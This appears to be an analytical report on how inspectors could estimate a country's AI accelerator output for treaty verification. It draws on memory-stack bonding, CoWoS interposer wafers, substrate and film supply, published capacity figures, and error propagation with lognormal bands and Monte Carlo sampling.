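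The table holds the number of stacks fixed, but these accelerators use different generations of memory. Samsung's stockpiled stacks, which Huawei puts in the 910C, are mostly 8-high. If the example's bonders made 8-high stacks at the same speed and yield per layer, they would make enough for 4.3 million 910Cs, equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s.

Memory bandwidth follows the number of stacks more closely than computing power does. The B300 has eight stacks and the 950DT has four, but both get one terabyte per second from each stack, so 23.3 million stacks would give a fleet of either chip the same total bandwidth. A stack count is therefore a better guide to how much text a country's accelerators could generate than to how large a model they could train. But the inspector also needs to know the generation of memory, since a Rubin gets 22 terabytes per second from its eight stacks.

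An inspector can count the stacks in a package by opening or X-raying one sample. The mix of products is harder to determine. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which together need 4.7 million working stacks, or 6.3 per accelerator. An inspector who assumed that all the stacks went into 910Cs would estimate 590,000 accelerators instead of 750,000. If the inspector assumed they all went into 950DTs, the estimate would be almost 1.2 million.

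The number of stacks per package is also rising. TrendForce relays a report that typical AI packages have gone from six stacks to eight, and AMD has announced a 12-stack accelerator, the MI455X. TSMC plans to make packages with about 20 stacks and ten compute dies by 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). At 20 stacks each, the bonders in the example would support only 1.1 million accelerators, although each would be much more powerful. A treaty that capped the number of accelerators but not their computing power would encourage countries to build larger ones.

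### How many packages fit on a wafer

Interposers set the second ceiling. A packaging plant makes them on round wafers 300 millimeters across, and the number of packages per wafer depends mainly on the interposer's size.

Epoch AI estimates that size from a layout of the dies, allowing 11 by 11 millimeters for each memory stack. The largest logic die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 26 by 33 millimeters. Two such dies side by side form a block of 52 by 33 millimeters, and a row of four stacks along each long side brings the total to 52 by 55 millimeters, or 2,860 square millimeters. The interposer in the example is therefore about 2,800 square millimeters, or roughly 53 millimeters on each side.

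A wafer has an area of 70,700 square millimeters, 25 times that of the interposer, but only 16 of these interposers fit because they are square and the wafer is round. This count assumes that the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable and that the plant lays out the interposers in straight rows and columns. Two rows fit on each side of the center line. The inner rows hold five interposers each. The outer rows hold three each, because the usable wafer is only 204 millimeters wide at their far edge and four interposers would need 212. The total is 3 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 16, which covers 63% of the wafer.

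Engineers have a common shortcut for this count:

**dies per wafer ≈ wafer area ÷ die area − π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)**

It works well for small dies but gives about 13 here, which is a fifth too low. For packages this large, an inspector should draw the grid.

As interposers get larger, the number that fit on a wafer falls faster than their area suggests. Packaging firms give interposer sizes in reticles, where one reticle is the 858 square millimeters that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC now makes interposers of up to 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. The counts in the table are for square interposers in straight rows and columns. Other shapes or staggered rows could change each count by one or two.

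| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Packages per wafer | Wafers for a million accelerators at 95% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles (the example) | 2,800 | 25 | 16 | 66,000 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,720 | 15 | 9 | 117,000 |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,150 | 8.7 | 5 | 211,000 |
| 14 reticles | 12,010 | 5.9 | 2 | 526,000 |

At the largest size, two-thirds of the wafer goes to waste. A wafer of 16 packages like the example's carries 32 logic dies and 128 memory stacks, but a wafer with two of the 2028 packages would carry only 20 logic dies and 40 memory stacks.

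Silicon bridges can eliminate the interposer wafer, as in Intel's EMIB, which sets small bridges into the substrate. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes EMIB as a competitor to CoWoS. Rectangular panels would waste less space than round wafers, and TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives mid-2027 as TSMC's target for pilot production on panels.

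To package all the memory from its 100 bonders, the country in the example has to start 2.91 million packages a year. At 16 per wafer, that takes 182,000 interposer wafers, or about 15,200 a month. If it had only 10,000 a month, it could make at most 1.82 million accelerators a year, and a third of its memory stacks would go unused. With 5.5-reticle interposers, it would need 27,000 wafers a month to package all the memory.

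### TSMC's capacity

The 15,200 wafers a month in the example would have taken roughly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. TSMC does not publish that capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

The forecast for 2026 now looks too low. In March, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) put TSMC's target at 125,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's June report gave 120,000 to 140,000. In July, the Taiwanese news site TechNews reported that the brokerage Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000. For 2027, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 a month.

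These figures are consistent with one another. Steady growth from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 140,000 a month at the end of 2026 would give 1.26 million wafers during 2026, close to the 1.3 million that investors projected in TrendForce's April report. Growth to 200,000 a month by the end of 2027 would give about 2 million that year, as they also projected. But most of the reports cite unnamed investors or suppliers, who may be repeating one another.

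In May, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At exactly 80%, a capacity of 200,000 in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022. That is plausible given the estimate for the end of 2023, but this is only a loose check.

The revision of the year-end figure from 100,000 to 140,000 wafers a month adds 480,000 wafers a year, enough for 7.3 million accelerators with interposers like the example's. That is more than the 5.9 million accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Analysts made this error about the world's most closely watched packaging company, so their estimates for a secretive one would probably be worse.

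TrendForce expects in its June report that packaging contractors will have capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month on top of TSMC's, so an inspector who looked only at TSMC could miss almost a third of the industry's capacity. TrendForce (2026) lists SPIL and Amkor among the contractors that have gained orders from TSMC's shortage. Adding up the companies' capacities can also count the same wafer twice. Zeng describes the contractor ASE as handling testing and the final attachment to the substrate for TSMC, so a wafer may pass through both companies.

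Some interposer wafers are used for processors that are not accelerators. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for such processors, which serve AI agents, to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. TechNews likewise attributes Mizuho's higher forecast to demand for server processors. An inspector who assumed that every interposer wafer held accelerators would overestimate the number of accelerators, and the error would grow as processors took a larger share of the wafers.

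### Which tools set the pace

Bonder counts are a poor measure of an interposer line's output because the line needs so few bonders. At ten bonds per package, just over nine bonders running at the example's speed and utilization could assemble all 2.91 million packages. Miscounting by one machine would change the estimate by about 11%. A plant could also keep several spares at little cost, or use placement tools and an oven instead of bonders.

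Bonders are therefore unlikely to limit the line's output, but public reports do not identify the tool that does. It is most likely one of the machines that process whole wafers, such as those that print and plate the wiring, thin the wafer or mold it. The output of these machines depends on the interposer's design. An interposer with four layers of wiring requires each wafer to pass through the lithography machine at least four times. Moving to six layers would cut the number of wafers the same machine can process by a third.

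Many of these tools also have other uses. TrendForce's April report notes that CoWoS does not need the $150 million-plus lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A country could use older machines, which ordinary chip factories already own, so finding them would reveal little about accelerators. TSMC also moves tools between processes. According to TrendForce, TSMC has reassigned equipment to expand capacity for the older CoWoS-S, while most of its new investment goes to CoWoS-L.

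For these reasons, it is easier to estimate wafers per month for the whole line than wafers per tool. Every interposer wafer goes through the whole line once, so inspectors can count wafers at whichever point is most convenient, such as where blank wafers enter the building or where the saw cuts finished ones. They do not need to know how many times each wafer visits each machine. Analysts also quote capacity in wafers per month, so inspectors can compare their estimates with outside figures.

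A tool count can still show that a line is about to expand. In July, Chen put delivery times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months in October. Inspectors who saw the orders would have at least that long before the new capacity started up. A tool count can also set an upper limit on a line's output. If the slowest group of machines on a declared line could process 20,000 wafers a month and the country reported 12,000, inspectors would want an explanation for the difference.

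Revenue is a weaker guide to the number of wafers. TrendForce's April report puts the average price of a CoWoS wafer at around $10,000, while Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. A billion dollars of revenue could therefore represent between 59,000 and 100,000 wafers.

### Checking demand against capacity

If the estimates of packaging capacity and accelerator production are both accurate, they should agree when the packaging lines are running at full capacity. We can test this quarter by quarter by comparing Epoch AI's production estimates for the four US designers with the analysts' capacity figures.

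| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity used by the four designers |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 83% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% |

The first two quarters are the best test because TSMC was short of capacity and almost every wafer should have had a buyer. A demand estimate 20% too high would have put demand at an impossible 118% of capacity. Agreement this close is encouraging, but some of it may be luck. The capacity ranges extend about 7% on either side of their midpoints, so the 99% could have been 93% or 106%. Epoch AI calls its result for the first quarter of 2025 fragile because many of its simulations put demand above supply.

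Other analysts' figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI's figure is 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan's is 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI's is 55,000 and JP Morgan's is 52,000. The largest disagreement is over Google's accelerators in 2024, where JP Morgan's figure of 70,000 wafers is 37% higher than Epoch AI's 51,000. JP Morgan counts all wafers bought by Broadcom, Google's design partner, and some of those may have been for other customers.

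Totals can also agree because errors cancel. Epoch AI estimated that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators and 4.3 million of the older Hopper generation, not counting most sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive gave 3 million and 4 million. The estimate was 15% too low for Blackwell and 8% too high for Hopper, but only 2% too low for the two together. Since a Blackwell is much more powerful than a Hopper, the error in total computing power would have been larger than 2%.

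The estimates were worse without financial data. Epoch AI first used evidence about data centers to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 accelerators, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. A country hiding accelerators would not publish financial accounts or figures that could be used to correct an estimate.

The lower shares later in 2025 are harder to interpret. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers used all of the year's capacity near zero, so the 13% left over is probably not just an estimation error. Some of that capacity may have been of the wrong type, since stocks of CoWoS-S packages built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

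In 2025 that remainder was about 84,000 wafers, enough for almost 1.3 million accelerators with interposers like the one in the example. The packaging capacity that outside analysts could not account for was enough to make the largest of the three test stockpiles, even though the company's customers publish their revenues.

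## Substrate supply as a separate upper limit

Every interposer needs a substrate, so the packaging capacity that analysts could not account for in 2025 would have needed about 1.3 million of them. The country in the example needs 2.91 million a year, one for each package it starts. Substrate makers use different materials and machines from memory makers, so inspectors can use substrate supply to estimate accelerator output without counting bonders.

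### How factories build a substrate

A substrate maker starts with a core, a stiff sheet of resin and woven glass cloth with copper wiring on both faces. Copper-plated holes connect the two faces. The maker then laminates insulating film onto each side, cures it, drills tiny holes in it with a laser and plates copper to form the next level of wiring. The maker repeats these steps for each further layer. The film contains no glass cloth, which would make the laser drilling harder, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog.

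These layers fan the wiring out from the closely spaced bumps under the interposer to the much larger solder balls that attach the package to a circuit board. Gotro (2018), in *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*, describes a simple design with one film layer on each side of the core. In February 2026, the Japanese substrate maker Shinko showed a far thicker design with nine layers on each side of a two-layer core, written as "9-2-9".

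Accelerators need larger substrates because they place more logic dies and memory stacks side by side, and more substrate layers because those chips have more signals to route and draw more current. *ABF*, by the investment writer nikhs, gives about six film layers for a PC processor and at least 18 for a current accelerator. The market research firm GII gives 12 to 20 for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300.

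Heat makes large substrates difficult to build. The data sheet *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA, 2021) lists grades of film that expand by 20 to 39 parts per million per degree Celsius. When warmed by 100 °C, a 100-millimeter length of the grade that expands least grows by 0.2 millimeters, while the same length of silicon grows by only about 0.03 millimeters. This difference bends the package, so makers of advanced substrates reinforce the core with glass cloth that expands very little.

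### From panels to accelerators

Factories build substrates on large rectangular panels and cut them apart at the end. The conversion is:

**accelerators = panel area × usable share × yield ÷ substrate area**

Yield here means the share of substrates that work multiplied by the packaging yield. Film sets a second limit, because a panel with more layers uses more of it:

**panel area ≤ film area ÷ film layers**

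Public descriptions of accelerators usually cover the chips and omit the substrate's size. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), for instance, lists the logic dies and memory stacks of a package laid out like the one in the example. The calculation below therefore assumes a substrate 100 millimeters on each side, with an area of 10,000 square millimeters. This size is probably generous, as it leaves more than 20 millimeters on every side of the example's interposer.

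Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, reports a brokerage's figures for a panel of 515 by 515 millimeters. It holds 270 substrates of 830 square millimeters but only 20 of 10,000, which means that the larger ones cover 75% of the panel. nikhs gives yields of 90–95% for substrates of this kind. At 90%, and with the example's packaging yield of 95%, one panel supports:

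**265,000 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000 = 17 accelerators**

The example's 2.77 million accelerators would thus take about 162,000 panels a year, or 13,500 a month. With 18 film layers each, those panels would use 770,000 square meters of film, or 0.28 square meters per accelerator.

A single flaw in any layer can ruin a substrate, so yield falls as area and layers grow. If flaws are scattered at random, then:

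**substrate yield = e^(−D × area × film layers)**

*D* is the number of fatal flaws per square millimeter of one layer. The table uses the value of *D* that gives the example's substrate a 90% yield. The last two rows assume square substrates.

| Substrate area (mm²) | Film layers | Substrates per panel | Yield | Good substrates per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 6 | 270 | 99.7% | 269 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
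| 30,000 | 18 | 4 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 24 | 4 | 66% | 2.6 |

Tripling the area cuts the number of good substrates per panel by a factor of six. Much of that loss occurs because three of the larger squares in a row would need 520 millimeters and the panel has only 515. Rectangular substrates might fit better. Designers are nevertheless moving toward larger substrates. Song cites expectations that the substrates for Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will have three to five times the area of those in 2026 products.

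The formula's results for the largest substrates are probably too favorable because it ignores warping. At a 2026 conference, SemiAnalysis saw a severely warped Intel test sample 240 millimeters square. Replacing the glass cloth with a solid glass core would make the substrate stiffer, but nikhs puts yields for glass cores at only 75–85%.

### Who makes the film, the cloth and the substrates

Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market for the film, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). TrendForce reported in 2025 that the company planned to raise capacity by 50% by 2030. Another plant, in Gifu Prefecture, will not open until 2032.

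Reports differ on how scarce the film is. Song writes that Ajinomoto's lines were nearly full in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company had begun to favor AI and other high-end customers. In June, however, Ajinomoto said it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today. Both could be true. According to Quartr's summary, Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from one shift to several, so a line that is full on one shift may still have much spare capacity. An inspector who treated today's film output as a hard limit could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

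Low-expansion glass cloth, made mainly by the Japanese company Nittobo, has been in shorter supply. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass lacked capacity. In *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (DIGITIMES, 2026), analysts describe several Taiwanese firms forming a second source, but they count new capacity as effective only after yields have risen and customers have approved the cloth. Nittobo plans to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

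The supply of specialized glass cloth limits the number of substrate cores, regardless of how many film layers are added to each core. A government could probably use ordinary glass cloth and accept more warping and a lower yield, so a shortage of the specialized cloth would slow a secret program but not necessarily stop it.

nikhs counts seven important substrate makers and places Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan well ahead in the most advanced products. Other makers include Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, AT&S in Austria, and Shinko, a long-established Japanese producer. A new factory costs $800 million to $1.2 billion by nikhs's figures, and customers take 30 to 36 months to approve its products.

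Their expansion plans are large:

- Ibiden approved about ¥500 billion of investment over three fiscal years, according to I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment* (2026). SemiMedia reports that its capacity, measured by area, will reach 2.5 times the 2024 level by 2027.
- Nvidia signed agreements in October 2026 with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) describes the target in its title.
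- Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans to invest about $1.2 billion more in Vietnam, according to Song.

Even so, Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expects the shortage to continue through 2028. If total substrate area grows 2.5-fold while each substrate triples in size, the industry can supply fewer packages than before.

### China's position

China depends on imported film. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, August 2026) put the country's self-sufficiency below 5% and described makers of domestic substitutes racing to win customers' approval, which GII says takes more than a year. Ajinomoto sells its film to substrate makers, so its customers in mainland China presumably already make substrates there.

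The reported 30% cut is less decisive than it sounds. Public figures for the world's film capacity are scarce, but the website PolicyRisk gives about 10 million square meters a year for Ajinomoto's main plant, which is probably reliable only as an order of magnitude. If China had been importing a tenth of that, or one million square meters a year, the cut would leave 700,000. That would be enough for 2.5 million accelerators like the example's, well above the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

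Without imports, China's film supply would be much tighter. If domestic film covered 5% of the same demand, it would be enough for about 180,000 accelerators, provided it was good enough for an 18-layer substrate. Foreign suppliers have struggled to meet that standard too. nikhs writes that Sekisui, Ajinomoto's nearest competitor, has only a few percent of the market, in less demanding products, after more than two decades of trying.

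### What the two estimates share

A substrate estimate does not depend on bonds per hour, stack height or stack yield, which are the worst uncertainties in a bonder count. It also relies on different companies and records, so a country that falsified its bonder logs would have to falsify its film purchases separately. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) tracks Taiwanese substrate production by pieces and value, and Japanese production by value and area.

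The two estimates still have some errors in common, because both depend on packaging yield and package design. Suppose an inspector assumes eight memory stacks and a 10,000-square-millimeter substrate, but the country is building packages with four stacks on substrates half that size. The bonders and the panels would each support twice as many accelerators as the inspector thought, so the two estimates would agree, but both would be half the true figure.

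Substrate makers and packaging firms plan around the same customers, which makes it harder for outside analysts to estimate the two capacities independently. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals that cover substrates, packaging and testing together. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028. If an analyst infers both substrate and packaging capacity from Nvidia's forecast, agreement between the two estimates doesn't confirm either one, because both come from the same source. Physical counts of panels and bonders would avoid this problem.

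### Why the limit may be far too high

Most substrates go into products other than accelerators. PC processors, server processors and network chips all use the same film. Ibiden raised its sales forecast from ¥310 billion to ¥330 billion, which Wccftech's *Agentic AI Is Pulling CPUs Back Into the Spotlight* attributes to general-purpose servers and switch chips. A government could take film and factory time from any of these products.

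A country whose civilian industry makes 100,000 panels a month, each with six film layers, could use the same lines to make about 33,000 panels a month with 18 layers for accelerators, because 18 layers take three times as many cycles of lamination, drilling and plating. The table compares that capacity with the bonder estimate and with PolicyRisk's figure for film.

| Limit | Accelerators a year |
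|---|---|
| The example's 100 bonders | 2.8 million |
| Converted civilian lines, 50% substrate yield | 3.8 million |
| Converted civilian lines, 90% substrate yield | 6.8 million |
| Ajinomoto's film, if all of it went into accelerators | 36 million |

The civilian lines could support almost two and a half times as many accelerators as the bonders can. To supply 100,000 hidden accelerators, the country would need to divert only 1.5% of the lines' work, which it could pass off as ordinary scrap.

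A factory used to making six-layer substrates may struggle to make 18-layer ones, and nikhs quotes a securities analyst who thinks Ibiden is the only company able to mass-produce the substrates for Nvidia's AI chips at a good yield. But even at a yield of 50%, which a government might accept, the civilian lines in the table still exceed the bonder estimate. Film is also cheap. GII's *ABF(味之素積層膜)* values the whole market at $514 million in 2024, which is about $51 a square meter across PolicyRisk's 10 million square meters, or $14 of film per accelerator.

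Stockpiling weakens the limit further. If each substrate took up a centimeter of height in its tray, 100,000 of them would fill ten cubic meters, less than a third of a standard 20-foot shipping container. A country could buy them before an agreement took effect and package accelerators for years without making or importing another. A substrate's wiring has to match the chips above it, so a stockpile becomes useless if the designer changes the layout. That would be a serious drawback for Nvidia, which releases new products frequently, but a secret packaging line could keep building the same accelerator.

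### When a substrate count helps

Film supply is most useful for testing very large claims. Anyone who alleged that a country was making 20 million accelerators a year would have to explain where it got 5.6 million square meters of film, more than half of PolicyRisk's figure for Ajinomoto. One million hidden accelerators would take 280,000 square meters. In a country that used a million square meters a year for all purposes, inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing that amount, but they would be unlikely to notice the 28,000 square meters needed for 100,000 accelerators.

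For smaller quantities, inspectors need to count large, high-layer substrates separately, because total unit counts are almost useless. SemiAnalysis found that the number of substrates Taiwan produced was roughly flat in the spring of 2026 because most go into PCs, even as data center chips pushed up the average price. If a country made 500 million small PC substrates a year and added the 2.91 million in the example, it would produce 0.6% more units but use 26% more film.

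Counting substrates separately by part number would be far more precise than either figure. Inspectors could start with the number of large substrates a factory made, subtract those it scrapped, stored, or sent to makers of server processors and network chips, and compare the remainder with the number of accelerator packages started. A 1% error in a count of 2.91 million is 29,000, roughly the number that one of the example's bonders supports in a year.

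This accounting works only for factories that inspectors know about. A commercial substrate plant is expensive and hard to hide, but a secret one could be much smaller, because at the example's yields, 100,000 accelerators a year would take about 16 panels a day.

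## Combining the factors and their errors

Memory, interposers and substrates each give an estimate of accelerator output, and each estimate depends on several uncertain numbers. The example's figure of 2.77 million accelerators a year comes from multiplying and dividing eight values. An inspector would know a few of them exactly, such as the number of hours in a year, but would have to estimate others from logs, visits and press reports.

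An uncertainty band is the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. A band of ×/÷ 1.5 runs from the median divided by 1.5 to the median times 1.5, where the median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. For the example's bonder speed, with a median of 600 bonds an hour, the band is 400 to 900.

### Why errors in a product add as logarithms

If an inspector overestimates bonder speed by a factor of 1.5 and utilization by a factor of 1.4, the estimate of output is too high by a factor of 2.1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 1.4 are 0.405 and 0.336, which add up to about 0.74, the logarithm of 2.1. If the estimate divides by a value, such as the number of stacks per accelerator, the logarithm of that value's error is subtracted instead.

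Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, explain that when many small independent effects multiply, the result tends toward a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. They found many published results that a symmetrical "plus or minus" range describes badly. One paper gave insulin levels in rats as 296 ± 172. If those levels followed a bell curve, 4% of the rats would have had negative insulin levels.

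They also recommend the ×/÷ notation, but use it for one standard deviation, which covers only about two-thirds of cases. Raising their factor to the power 1.645 converts it to a 90% band, so their ×/÷ 1.5 would become ×/÷ 1.95.

### The band for the example

When errors are independent, some run high while others run low, and they partly cancel. The squares of the logarithms then add:

**combined band = e^√(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + …)**

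Each *b* is the natural logarithm of one factor's band. The bands below are judgments based on the evidence about throughput, defects and running hours.

| Factor | Median | Band | b | b² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonder count | 100 | ×/÷ 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 3% |
| Bonds per hour | 600 | ×/÷ 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 | 55% |
| Utilization | 60% | ×/÷ 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 | 38% |
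| Stack yield | 88.6% | ×/÷ 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 3% |
| Packaging yield | 95% | ×/÷ 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 1% |
| **Sum** | | | **0.981** | **0.298** | **100%** |

The square root of 0.298 is 0.546, and e^0.546 is 1.73. If the errors are independent, the example's output is therefore 2.77 million ×/÷ 1.73, or 1.6 to 4.8 million accelerators a year.

If every error ran in the same direction, the logarithms themselves would add. Their sum, 0.981, gives a band of ×/÷ 2.67, or 1.0 to 7.4 million. A symmetrical range around 2.77 million that reached 7.4 million would extend down to minus 1.8 million, which is impossible. If the errors are independent, output should fall outside the wider 1.0 to 7.4 million range only about three times in a thousand.

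Both results assume the accelerator's design is known, so they include no error in stack height or stacks per package. Such errors could change the estimate by a further factor of two.

People who set ranges by judgment can easily make them too narrow. Epoch AI considered $35,000 to $40,000 a reasonable central 50% range for the price of one Nvidia product, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000 in a step it called "somewhat unprincipled". On a lognormal curve, a central 50% range of $35,000 to $40,000 implies a 90% range of about $32,000 to $44,000.

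### Shares that cannot pass 100%

Yield and utilization cannot exceed 100%, but a lognormal curve has no upper limit. The curve becomes misleading when the median multiplied by the band exceeds 100%. This happens with any band wider than ×/÷ 1.13 for a stack yield of 88.6%, or wider than ×/÷ 1.05 for a packaging yield of 95%.

The example stays just inside these limits, with upper ends of 97.5% and 99.75%. The curve still puts about 2% of its probability on an impossible stack yield and 4% on an impossible packaging yield. This has little effect on the result because the two yields account for only 4% of the variance. It would matter more on a line with poor yield, where 70% with a band of ×/÷ 1.5 would reach 105%.

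One remedy is to put the band on the odds of success. A yield of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Tripling those odds gives a yield of 87.5%, and dividing them by three gives 44%, but no multiple of the odds takes the yield past 100%. Another remedy is to put the band on the loss per layer. If the example's 1% loss could be half or twice as large, stack yield would range from 78.5% to 94.2%, extending further below the median than above it.

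### Where inspectors should put their effort

Speed and utilization account for 93% of the variance, so better information about anything else hardly narrows the result.

| What inspectors learn | Band | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | ×/÷ 1.73 | 1.6–4.8 million |
| Exact bonder count and exact yields | ×/÷ 1.69 | 1.6–4.7 million |
| Utilization to within ×/÷ 1.1 | ×/÷ 1.55 | 1.8–4.3 million |
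| Speed to within ×/÷ 1.1 | ×/÷ 1.46 | 1.9–4.0 million |
| Speed and utilization, each to within ×/÷ 1.1 | ×/÷ 1.22 | 2.3–3.4 million |
| Total bonds made, to within ×/÷ 1.1 | ×/÷ 1.15 | 2.4–3.2 million |

The total number of bonds made is the most useful figure because it replaces three factors: the number of machines, their speed and their running hours. Trustworthy counters on the bonders would therefore be far more useful than a perfect inventory of the declared machines.

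Without counters, inspectors could time a sample of bonders. If individual bonders differ from the fleet's average speed by ×/÷ 1.5, timing 16 chosen at random would establish that average to within about ×/÷ 1.1, because the error in an average of independent measurements shrinks with the square root of their number. Applying one brochure speed to all 100 machines would not reduce the error this way, because every machine's estimate would share the same error.

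### Errors that move together

On a new line, engineers are likely to run the bonders cautiously, stop them often and scrap many stacks, so speed, utilization and stack yield would all be low together. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that the HBM projects of CXMT and JHICC, another Chinese memory maker, were still in early verification, the stage at which this is most likely.

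The formula needs an extra term for each pair of related factors:

**combined band = e^√(b₁² + b₂² + … + 2 × r₁₂ × b₁ × b₂ + …)**

The correlation *r* is 0 for unrelated errors, 1 for errors that always move together and −1 for errors that always move in opposite directions.

| Assumption | Band | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and utilization correlated at −0.5 | ×/÷ 1.50 | 1.9–4.1 million |
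| No correlation | ×/÷ 1.73 | 1.6–4.8 million |
| Speed, utilization and stack yield correlated at 0.5 | ×/÷ 2.04 | 1.4–5.6 million |
| The same three correlated at 1 | ×/÷ 2.33 | 1.2–6.4 million |
| All five factors correlated at 1 | ×/÷ 2.67 | 1.0–7.4 million |

Bonder speed and utilization are plausibly negatively correlated where DRAM dies are scarce, because a faster bonder finishes its dies sooner and sits idle longer. Output then changes little with speed. No public data measure speed, utilization and yield together on one line, so an inspector would have to guess even the sign of the correlation between speed and utilization, the two largest factors.

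When inspectors can tell whether a line is new, they should also adjust the medians to match. A new line running 100 bonders at 400 bonds an hour, with 40% utilization and 97% yield per layer, would support about 960,000 accelerators a year. Under the band for independent errors, the chance of an output that low is less than one in a thousand.

The correlation assumed in a published range is not always obvious. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Google's suppliers shipped 232,000 to 399,000 TPU v7s and 29,000 to 229,000 of the older v6e. Its range for the total, 261,000 to 628,000, runs from the sum of the lower limits to the sum of the upper limits, as if both estimates were always too high or too low together. Independent errors would give roughly 313,000 to 573,000. An error in estimating Google's total spending would push both counts in the same direction, but an error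 in dividing that spending between the two products would push them in opposite directions, so the published range is probably too wide.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Instead of using a formula, an inspector can let a computer draw thousands of possible values for each factor and see how the results spread. This is called Monte Carlo sampling. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, sets out a general procedure. Applied to the example in a spreadsheet, it goes as follows:

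1. Choose a number of trials, such as 10,000, and give each trial its own row.
2. For each factor in the row, draw a random number *z* from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In most spreadsheets, NORM.S.INV(RAND()) does this.
3. Multiply the factor's median by its band raised to the power *z* ÷ 1.645. Nine times in ten, the value will fall inside the band.
4. If a yield or the utilization exceeds 100%, draw that factor again. About one row in 15 will need this.
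5. Put the row's values into the formula for accelerators per year.
6. Sort the 10,000 results. The median lies in the middle, and the 500th and 9,500th results mark the ends of the 90% band.

Here is one trial:

| Factor | z | Value in this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders | 1.2 | 107.2 |
| Bonds per hour | −0.8 | 493 |
| Utilization | 0.5 | 66.5% |
| Stack yield | −0.3 | 87.1% |
| Packaging yield | 0.6 | 96.7% |
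| **Accelerators a year** | | **2.70 million** |

If the spreadsheet is right, the sorted results should run from about 1.6 to 4.8 million. More trials make the answer steadier, but halving the sampling error in the average takes four times as many.

The inspector makes speed, utilization and stack yield move together by drawing one more number, *m*, for the maturity of the line in that trial. The inspector then calculates *z* = 0.707 × *m* + 0.707 × *e* for each factor, where *e* is a separate draw for each. This gives a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

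Sampling also works with ranges of any shape. Epoch AI needs this for AMD, where it thinks AI accelerators make up 15% to 70% of the company's inventory, with a median of 40%. The lower end is the median divided by 2.7, but the upper end is the median times 1.75. Epoch AI can also count the trials that give an impossible result. In about 5% of all trials, the four US designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world's makers supplied.

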